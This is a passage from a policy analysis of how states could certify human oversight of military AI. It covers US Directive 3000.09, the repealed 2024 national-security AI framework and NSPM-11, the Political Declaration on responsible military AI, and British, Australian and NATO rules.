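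The pledge seems hard to confirm directly. Published doctrine and launch rules would help, but a secret order could override them. A defector or an intercepted message might reveal an automatic trigger, but a lack of such reports would prove little. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a related pledge that would be easier to check, in which nuclear states forgo uncrewed bombers and submarines armed with nuclear weapons. As far as they knew, no state had deployed these in 2021. A rival could at least look for the vehicles, but a crew on board a bomber would not prove that a human decided to send it.

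By 2026 the sentence still had supporters, but its future under Donald Trump was unclear. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called it helpful and suggested that Trump and Xi could reaffirm it. After the two leaders' September summit in Washington, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These measures could help in the minutes after a malfunction, but they do not limit what either side builds.

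Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in three different ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." These would be very different rules. A general who launches an operation in which drones choose their own targets would follow the last rule but break the first.

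The Chinese account is broader still. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They mention neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. Even the subject of the agreement is uncertain, because the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This may be only a change of name, but if a lawyer takes the new term literally, it might not cover an ordinary targeting program. The 2024 sentence is narrower than any of these versions, but a ministry could more easily turn it into a certificate.

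### Five sentences, graded

The table grades five sentences that a ministry might put in a certificate, ordered roughly from safety practice to restraint. The grades are judgments, made on the assumption that the ministry attaches no evidence.

| Sentence | Clarity of meaning | Incentive to lie | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every autonomous weapon receives a senior review. | Fair, if the state defines "autonomous" and "senior" | Low in peacetime, higher in war | Very little without the records |
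| Commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over every use of force. | Poor | Almost none, because nearly any practice fits | Nothing |
| Our uncrewed boats in disputed waters fire only if someone fires on them. | Good | Low in peacetime, high in a crisis | A good deal, by watching the boats |
| A human makes every decision to use nuclear weapons. | Fair | Low for a state with secure forces, higher for one that fears a surprise attack | Very little |
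| We train no model above a stated size for cyber attack. | Good on size, poor on purpose | High | Something about size, very little about purpose |

The promise of a senior review is believable, but it may not mean much, because an official could sign a hundred approvals in an afternoon without breaking it. The promise would mean more if the ministry also certified what the reviewer must examine and that the reviewer can refuse approval.

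The promise about uncrewed boats is the easiest to check, because the rival's own sailors would see a violation. The two sides might still disagree about who fired first, and the ministry could blame a malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre think that a rule of this kind could be stable if every country adopted it. Their example of how such rules fail is from the First World War, when the old law of naval warfare required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships. Surfacing put the submarines in danger, and the incentive to break the rules proved too strong. A navy that expects to lose its boats if the other side fires first will be under similar pressure.

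The cyber sentence is hard to check, although its number makes it look the most precise. Satellite photographs of data centres might help a rival check the number, but they do not show what the training is for. A model that learns to find and repair flaws in software also learns much of what an attacker needs, so the ministry could train it for defence, use it for attack and insist that the certificate was true. It could also train several models just below the limit. Removing the words "for cyber attack" would make the sentence much easier to check, but it would then ban large models for every purpose, and few governments would sign it.

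The sentence about "appropriate human judgment" is the least useful, although it may be the most likely to be true. In one army, an officer studies each target for ten minutes before approving it. In another, an officer approves a list of 80 targets in 20 minutes, or 15 seconds each. In a third, a commander sends a drone to search an area for a day and attack whatever matches a description. All three ministries can honestly certify that the judgment was appropriate, because each decides what the word means. An analyst in a rival capital therefore can't tell from the certification which of these practices an army follows.

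Official language of this kind is common. The US Defense Department's AI principles, which Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has a similar phrase. There is a reasonable case for the word "appropriate", because no single level of supervision suits every use of force. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire within seconds, while a strike on a building can wait for legal review. Vague principles can also help inside a government, where, as Horowitz and Scharre note, officials who want safer systems can cite them in arguments with colleagues.

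A drafter can keep that flexibility by setting a separate rule for each class of weapon. For strikes on buildings, the ministry might certify that an officer sees a current image of every target and can cancel the attack until the weapon is released. For missile defence, it might certify that a sailor switches on the automatic mode and can switch it off. The army that sends a drone out for a day could not truthfully certify that it follows the rule on buildings, but the army that approves a target every 15 seconds might still be able to, so the ministry would have to add a minimum review time or a checklist.

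## The oversight to be certified: United States rules from 2012 to 2026

An analyst reading a certificate needs to know which rules it refers to and how long they are likely to last. The United States is a useful case because it has published enough of its rules on military AI for an outsider to draft a certificate. An outsider drafting one in November 2024 would have relied mostly on a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons and a White House framework for other uses of AI in national security. In June 2026, a new president rescinded the framework and ordered a rewrite of the directive.

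### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. The core of the policy stayed the same, according to an official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and had earlier co-written *AI and International Stability*, told reporters it was "not a major policy change".

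Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone that an operator sends after a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, because the column counts as a specific group. A model of tank does not, so a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if the operator can watch it and call off an attack.

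Only autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, and some of those are exempt. A gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles is exempt if an operator supervises it, as are supervised systems that defend staffed bases or deployed uncrewed boats. These exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, so a supervised gun that picked out enemy soldiers approaching a base would need senior approval. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, which might include a jammer that chooses for itself which radars to disrupt.

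Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities. A rival might worry most about the cyber exclusion. An AI agent that broke into a power grid and chose what to shut down would need no approval under 3000.09, even if it had little or no human supervision.

Software that recommends targets is a harder case. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, and it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds and ranks the targets but an operator chooses which to engage. The arrangement in the previous section, in which an officer approves 80 targets in 20 minutes, would therefore probably avoid senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for this reason that the definition should change. It would treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when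 to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt goes through senior review twice. The table shows the main differences between the reviews.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
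| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | The weapon, the training and the doctrine have demonstrably allowed it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
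| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Early research needs none of these signatures, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at a later purchasing milestone. Fielding means operational use, which includes sending a prototype into combat but not exercises or experiments.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This test is hard to apply to machine learning. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that even small changes to a dataset can alter a model's behaviour in significant and hard-to-interpret ways. It adds that the testing a review requires can take longer than a company needs to build the next version. An army that retrains its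 drones every week could in good faith regard each update as minor and, after a year, have a very different weapon from the one officials approved.

The duty to test is broader than the duty to seek senior approval, since it also covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons exempt from that approval. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must test again after software changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. But the directive sets no numerical pass mark, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The previous section's drones could meet that standard with either a 2% or a 0.5% annual chance of attacking the wrong thing.

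In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. On a plain reading, the waiver removes the senior reviews but leaves in place the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it.

The Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, its officials have approved, or whether they have ever refused one. The directive is good evidence that a review procedure exists, since thousands of American officials and contractors have to work from the same public text, but it is much weaker evidence of how strictly the department applies that procedure.

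### Memorandum 25 and its framework

Most military and intelligence uses of AI involve no weapon for these officials to review. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, dealt with many of these uses. It covered AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes the computer systems used for military and intelligence work, but left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09.

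Most of the framework's nine prohibitions protected individuals from their own government, for instance from tracking based solely on the exercise of free speech or from a final immigration decision by a machine. A foreign defence ministry would have cared more about two others. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervisors. They also could not remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This last prohibition was broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on a few weeks later, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

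The framework permitted a second category, high-impact uses, with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, national security, human rights or safety. The framework presumed several activities to be high-impact, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time, based only on biometric data, for military action. It also listed malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the changes risk making the software spread on its own or damage critical infrastructure. The framework therefore covered part of the gap left by the cyber exclusion in 3000.09.

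Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits, test it in a realistic context and train its operators, including in how to avoid relying on it too much. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not to use it. Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it and review it periodically. The agency also needed an evaluation by someone outside the development team, but only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be its own Chief AI Officer.

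One weakness of this oversight was that each agency's Chief AI Officer was responsible for compliance but also for promoting AI and removing barriers to its use. The officer normally chaired the agency's AI Governance Board and could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, with renewals. A waiver required a written finding that the practice would increase certain risks, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Privacy and civil liberties officers provided some separate oversight, but they too reported to the head of the agency.

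The framework's records would have been more useful to a foreign analyst than anything in 3000.09. Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses every year and report each waiver to the adviser within three days. Most of this stayed inside the government, but the Defense Department had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were active. Oversight officials had to publish as much of their annual reports as secrecy allowed.

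A public count of waivers is hard to interpret without the total number of high-impact uses, which the framework did not require anyone to publish. Ten waivers would be reassuring if the department had 200 such uses but alarming if it had 12. Still, a sudden jump in waivers from 10 to 60 would have given a rival a good reason to ask questions.

### What changed in 2026

The first change came in defense secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the strategy as putting speed first. The department has used the term "Responsible AI" since 2021 for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. The strategy clarified that the term means using models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This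 is the "any lawful use" rule at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

There are two reasonable arguments for the rule: commanders need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a system during an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how armies fight. But a supplier's usage policy also gives a rival state some assurance that doesn't depend on the ministry. "Any lawful use" removes that assurance and leaves the government's own lawyers to decide the limits.

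The change also shows that the same label can cover different policies. A certificate stating that the Pentagon "follows Responsible AI" would have been true in both 2024 and 2026, but in 2026 the label would have included a rule against the company limits that some people might have assumed were part of it in 2024. An analyst therefore needs the text that the label refers to, with its date.

The larger change came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. It rescinded and replaced Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance" with immediate effect. NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out part of Memorandum 25, so it is hard to read "associated guidance" as excluding it. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive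 on AI*, called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, describes NSPM-11 as part of a broader effort to speed up American AI and roll back Biden-era oversight.

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce several documents, three of which matter for a certificate. The defense secretary, whom the memorandum calls the Secretary of War, had to update Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had to issue a new policy, with reporting requirements, for governing AI in national security systems. The third document was a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

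As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a rewritten Directive 3000.09. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the two-stage review as current. There was no public sign of the governance policy either, but this is weaker evidence that it does not exist, because agencies can circulate such a policy without publishing it. The annex is classified, so its absence from public view is not evidence of whether it exists.

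The 2023 directive appears to remain in force, because an order to update a rule does not repeal it. But NSPM-11 removed the framework immediately and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement, so agencies may have gone three months or longer without one.

A drafter in December 2026 could still have cited NSPM-11, which requires that AI for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllable as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires testing, holds commanders accountable and forbids unlawful surveillance. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, which could prove better than anything in the framework. But these are mostly goals and plans. NSPM-11 itself contains no list of prohibited uses comparable to the framework's, no annual inventory and no public count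 of waivers.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating a new command for the weapons that the directive governs. Hegseth announced this Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November sets a goal of beginning initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command is to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the army or navy does for itself. The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so the command would need the same approvals as any other part of it. But the directive names the officials who must submit weapons for review, and the list includes the head of Special Operations Command but not the head of the new command, which did not exist when the directive was written. The rewrite of the directive would be the obvious place to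 add that official.

### Congress, auditors and testers

A rival gets more assurance from these rules if someone outside the executive can tell when officials break them. The courts offer little help, because both the framework and NSPM-11 state that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government. A judge would have to find some other law that the officials had broken.

Congress has more scope for oversight. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act adds a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. Together, these notices and reports come close to covering what a foreign analyst would want to know: whether the rule has changed,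 which weapons the Pentagon has approved, and when it has waived the review.

The analyst will not see most of it. A cleared legislator could force a hearing over a careless waiver, but may well think a particular waiver was justified, and has no duty to tell a rival about it. These laws also require the department to inform Congress about its decisions but do not require it to keep the two reviews, so Hegseth could abolish the reviews and comply by sending Congress a letter.

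The volume of paperwork is another problem. Congress required about 500 reports from the Defense Department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Saving that time is harmless if officials still check the facts. Otherwise, a report or a certificate would no longer be evidence that anyone had examined the subject.

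In August 2025 the Pentagon had its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who oversees Responsible AI, report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That under secretary is also one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The move leaves fewer people in a position to disagree, although one person can do both jobs conscientiously.

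Auditors have produced the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon's oversight works. On 14 November 2024, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) published an evaluation of how well the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) governed and acquired AI. *CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG* (Smith, 2024) reports that the evaluation found delays at the office.

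Two years later, little had improved. As of February 2026, the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In 2022 the Pentagon had set itself 64 tasks to put Responsible AI into practice. By April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them, according to the same audit, as reported in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). It had therefore completed 55% of the tasks, against a target of 76% by the end of fiscal 2025. The audit also found that the department counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made its AI more trustworthy.

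These findings embarrass the Pentagon, but they also make an American certificate somewhat more believable. A state whose auditors publish that seven of ten oversight posts are empty will find it harder to certify that its oversight is fully staffed. An analyst should expect fewer false claims on any subject that GAO examines, and should give little weight to the absence of scandal in a country where nobody publishes audits. But GAO can only make recommendations, and in the same report it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out some of its earlier ones.

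According to GAO's report, Pentagon officials also counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, a figure that would have been useful in a certificate. The count is not limited to high-impact uses, so it is not the framework's inventory, and a single total does not measure risk. Civilian agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to a separate GAO report on generative AI. Without the framework, no public rule clearly requires the Pentagon to keep an equivalent list.

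The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a different sort of check because it can examine the weapons themselves. Under Directive 3000.09 it sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees meet those standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut of roughly half its staff, but its duties under the directive stayed the same. With half as many people to examine a growing number of autonomous weapons, the office will probably give each one less attention, although a smaller office may work more efficiently.

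### A certificate from November 2024

The table gives a plausible draft of a five-line certificate that the United States could have filed in November 2024, after the framework came out and before the change of president. It also shows the state of each rule in December 2026.

| Line | Where the rule came from | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials approve autonomous weapons before formal development and before fielding, unless an exemption or waiver applies. | Directive 3000.09 | Still held, with a rewrite overdue |
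| Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon goes through realistic testing and a legal review. | Directive 3000.09 | Still held, with fewer testers |
| No agency may use AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. | The framework | No longer held |
| From late April 2025, agencies will assess, test and monitor all high-impact AI, unless a waiver applies. | The framework | No longer held |
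| Agencies will list their high-impact uses every year, and the Defense Department will publish its number of waivers. | The framework | No longer held |

Two of the five lines survived. "Held" refers only to the rule, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon reviewed every weapon it should have in either year.

The fourth line is in the future tense because agencies did not yet have to follow the framework's minimum practices in November 2024. The framework gave them 180 days to begin. An official who wrote "agencies test all high-impact AI" would have certified something that the rules did not yet require and that may well have been untrue. The practices took effect in April 2025 and lasted at most until NSPM-11, about 13 months later.

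The loss of the third line may have changed the least in practice, though it sounds the most alarming. Congress put a similar principle into the fiscal 2025 defence act, as a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The president's launch procedures may contain the same rule. It would have been better to cite these sources too, if secrecy allowed it, because a line that rests on several rules can survive the repeal of one.

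The last line is probably the most serious loss for an analyst abroad, although it did not restrict anyone's use of AI. It was the only one that would have given outsiders a new number every year to compare with the previous year's.

The certificate would have been accurate in November 2024 but mostly out of date by June 2026, because rule changes had made three of its lines untrue. An analyst could have been entirely right to trust the officials who signed it. The calculations earlier in this account concerned violators who file false certificates, and punishing them does nothing to stop an honest certificate from going out of date.

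### Rules that one president can replace

All five rules were orders from the executive to itself. A deputy secretary of defense signed Directive 3000.09, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress. NSPM-11 ended the framework with only the president's signature. A statute would be harder to change, since both houses would have to agree, but Congress has so far mostly required information about the Pentagon's rules rather than writing the rules itself. Even where a law is necessary, officials may be able to proceed without it. Creating a new unified command requires authorisation by statute, according to Vincent, yet the November memo says that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

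The framework lasted 19 months, but some other executive rules have lasted much longer. Directive 3000.09 has existed for 14 years, under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it to review the legality of new weapons, but it has done so as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton.

The three had much the same legal standing, so something else must explain the difference. One likely explanation is that the armed forces want weapons that work and do not want to commit war crimes, so they have their own reasons to keep testing and legal review. The framework, by contrast, came from the White House, added work for agencies and was strongly associated with one president. Three cases can't prove this, but they suggest that an analyst should ask who inside the state would fight to keep a rule,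 as well as what kind of document it is in.

How long a rule has to last depends on what the rival does in response. Suppose a rule has a 5% chance of repeal each year, and the rival is certain the state follows it today. The rule has a 95% chance of lasting one year but only a 77% chance of lasting five. Under the 0.90 threshold from the ministry's example, the rival could safely postpone its own weapon for a year and then look again, but it could not safely cancel a programme assuming the rule would last five years.

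The best defence of frequent revision is that keeping an old rule can be worse than changing it. The definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed since 2012, while software has taken over much of the work of finding and ranking targets. If CSIS is right, a Pentagon that kept the 2023 text for another decade could certify full compliance while its most important targeting systems went unreviewed. The White House gives a similar reason for the annual reviews in NSPM-11, which are meant to keep guidance current as AI changes. Tan (2026) takes a middle position in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

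This defence is convincing for definitions and test methods. It is less convincing for the framework, because the administration removed the whole document before its replacement was ready, rather than revising it. Wood and Hamilton doubt that bureaucratic reform can remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly. They would instead place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, at each company's discretion, so that much of the evidence for a review already exists when the weapon is finished. That would speed up the existing procedure without weakening it, although advisers who help to design a weapon may later find that weapon harder to criticise.

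A rival can also accept revisions more easily if it can see them. NSPM-11 was public, so any foreign ministry could read on 5 June 2026 that the framework was gone. The classified annex is more troubling because outsiders cannot know whether it contains exceptions to the public rules or additional restrictions. A state that wanted its certificate to be useful would therefore list the exact text and date behind each line, and who can change it. It would also declare whether any secret document creates exceptions, even if it could not reveal what they are. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe that declaration, but an official who knew of a secret exception could not sign a certificate denying it without lying.

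## National measures under the Political Declaration on military AI

Directive 3000.09 binds only American officials, but in 2023 the United States used the Political Declaration to ask other governments to adopt similar practices. The two-page text lists ten measures for the responsible use of military AI. A ministry drafting a certificate could work from this list, although the Political Declaration does not require anyone to file a certificate.

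In arms control, a declaration gives facts about a state's forces, but the Political Declaration contains none. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that it is not legally binding and adds no new obligations under international law. Only Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop it. Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army.

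American officials announced the declaration in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched it that November with 45 other states, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). In October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said close to 60 states had endorsed it, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. More recent counts are hard to find.

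China was the most prominent state absent from the launch, as Wang noted in the South China Morning Post. The State Department's list from that month also lacked Russia, India, Israel and Ukraine. Russia, Israel and Ukraine were then at war, so the early endorsers did not include several of the states with the most immediate use for military AI.

### Ten measures for safe practice

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration recommends, among other measures, that armed forces adopt its principles and that states take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful. Senior officials should oversee AI with high-consequence uses, and staff should take appropriate care. Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand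 its limits. The training should also reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without thinking.

Another three measures deal with design. Each system should have a well-defined use, states should try to minimise unintended bias, and their own defence staff should be able to audit the data and documentation behind a system. The last two measures call for testing throughout a system's life and for safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

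All ten measures in the Declaration are safety practices. None involves giving up a weapon, and none mentions nuclear weapons, so when a state endorses them, its rivals learn little that they had not already assumed.

The measures cover far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks mention payroll, recruitment and promotion software. They explain that the bias measure covers only "unintended" bias because an army short of air-defence specialists might deliberately design its promotion screening software to favour them. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which Steene and Jenks interpret as requiring more rigorous tests where failure would do more harm.

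Two of the measures are also narrower than they look. The senior oversight measure covers the development and deployment of AI but not its use, so a general who approves a targeting program before it enters service has satisfied it, even if officers later use the program carelessly. Other measures cover the officers' training and care. The audit measure requires access only for a state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks say it is not meant to give access to anyone outside the defence establishment, which excludes both foreign inspectors and civilian auditors such as America's GAO.

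### A promise to publish

Endorsers also make six promises about carrying out the measures. The only one about reporting is to make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". A press release is enough for the first half. The second half has no deadline, format or recipient, and each state decides what information is appropriate. A state that published one page in 2024 and nothing since could reasonably claim to have complied.

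This arrangement is weaker than what the first section called reporting of rules, in which an international body at least receives the text. Under the Political Declaration, nobody has a duty to collect, compare or ask questions about what states publish. A real reporting duty would require a common questionnaire and a due date, so that an analyst could compare answers and notice which endorsers had not replied. A review would also require someone with the right to challenge an answer.

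### Implementation with and without the United States

The endorsers did more to keep their promise to continue discussions. The State Department hosted a first plenary meeting on 19–20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. UN Web TV's description of a UN side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists exchanges between experts, sharing of best practices and help for states with less capacity.

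Meetings like these can teach a defense ministry how to test a drone, but they are much less useful to a rival state that has not endorsed the Declaration and does not attend.

By July 2026 the United States had suspended its efforts on the initiative, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), even though the initiative had gained considerable support among like-minded states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also treats the capacity-building work as having ended, and suggests that another group of states could take it over. It is unclear whether the United States still considers itself an endorser, since a government can stop leading an initiative without withdrawing its endorsement.

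The Declaration gives the United States no special role, so the other four chairs could call a meeting themselves. If there has been a second plenary, it has attracted little public notice. This experience suggests that the body receiving certificates under a certification scheme should have its own staff and budget, because a scheme run by one foreign ministry can stop when that ministry loses interest.

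### The United Kingdom's rules

Britain endorsed the declaration early and has published unusually detailed rules. The main ones are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, a directive on how the ministry develops and uses AI. According to its cover note, the ministry needs to assure its leaders and staff, Parliament and the public that it is adopting AI safely. That list does not include foreign governments, though they can also read the directive.

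The UK Ministry of Defence first issued JSP 936 internally. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that officials were working to publish Part 1, and the public version is dated November 2024. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, has not been generally available, so outsiders cannot read the method that project teams use to apply the rule in Part 1.

*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarises the directive. The directive requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The table compares these rules with the Political Declaration's ten measures and combines some measures that overlap. The table matches them by subject,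 so a British rule may be stricter or looser than the measure beside it.

| Measure | Closest British public text | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces adopt the principles. | JSP 936 governs AI across the ministry. | Met in public text |
| Legal reviews or similar steps keep AI use lawful. | AI must comply with national and international law. | Met as a rule, but the quality of the reviews is hidden |
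| Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI. | The ministry reports a responsible officer in each major organisation. | Stated; a record of projects that officers stopped would be evidence |
| Staff take care and understand a system's limits. | Principles of responsibility and understanding | Stated; training records would be evidence |
| The state minimises unintended bias. | Principle of bias and harm mitigation | Stated; test results would be evidence |
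| Testing and safeguards last for a system's whole life. | Principle of reliability, with guidance on safety and assurance | Stated; test results and incident reports would be evidence |
| Every system has a well-defined use. | The reliability principle comes closest. | Impossible to judge without a list of systems and their uses |
| Defence staff can audit data and design. | The guidance on assurance comes closest. | Impossible to judge, because only insiders see the records |

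A rival can check only the first row by reading documents. It could easily confirm a British certificate that listed the rules and their dates, but it would have to trust the ministry to accept a certificate that every system had passed its tests.

The row on senior officials is the most promising for tracking progress. In May 2024, UK defence organisations were still nominating officers to be accountable for AI ethics. By the time of a 2025 progress report, each major organisation had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But the Ministry of Defence describes the progress report as a summary of its work "through the lens of" these officers, which makes it weaker evidence than GAO's audit of the Pentagon. A House of Lords committee has provided some outside scrutiny by examining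 AI in weapon systems, and the government has replied to its report.

Rules can also be hard to apply even when everyone means to follow them. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) goes through the directive's requirements and examines the practical challenges of implementing them. The 2024 minutes mention the question of how AI might change the process for urgent equipment purchases. That question would matter to a rival as much as the Pentagon's waivers do.

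### Australia and NATO

Australia, a smaller military power, also endorsed the Political Declaration. GovCon Exec's *Australia Signs US-Led Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of AI* reports that the Australian government committed to promoting safe and secure military AI and said it would stay active in international discussions. These statements fulfil the promise to make the commitment public. An analyst filling in the British table for Australia would have to search for the domestic rules separately, because endorsement does not oblige the government to send them to anyone.

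Many endorsers had already accepted much of the content as members of NATO, which adopted principles of responsible use for AI in 2021. In the principle on bias, which Steene and Jenks quote, the allies promise "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. The Political Declaration took the wording of its measure on bias from a Pentagon principle that calls for "deliberate steps", and it is almost the same as NATO's. An ally that followed the NATO principle could therefore endorse the measure without changing anything.

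NATO's principles therefore give a rival no better evidence than the Political Declaration does. They may be more useful among allies, who already share secrets and could show each other test results that they would not publish.

### Submissions to the United Nations

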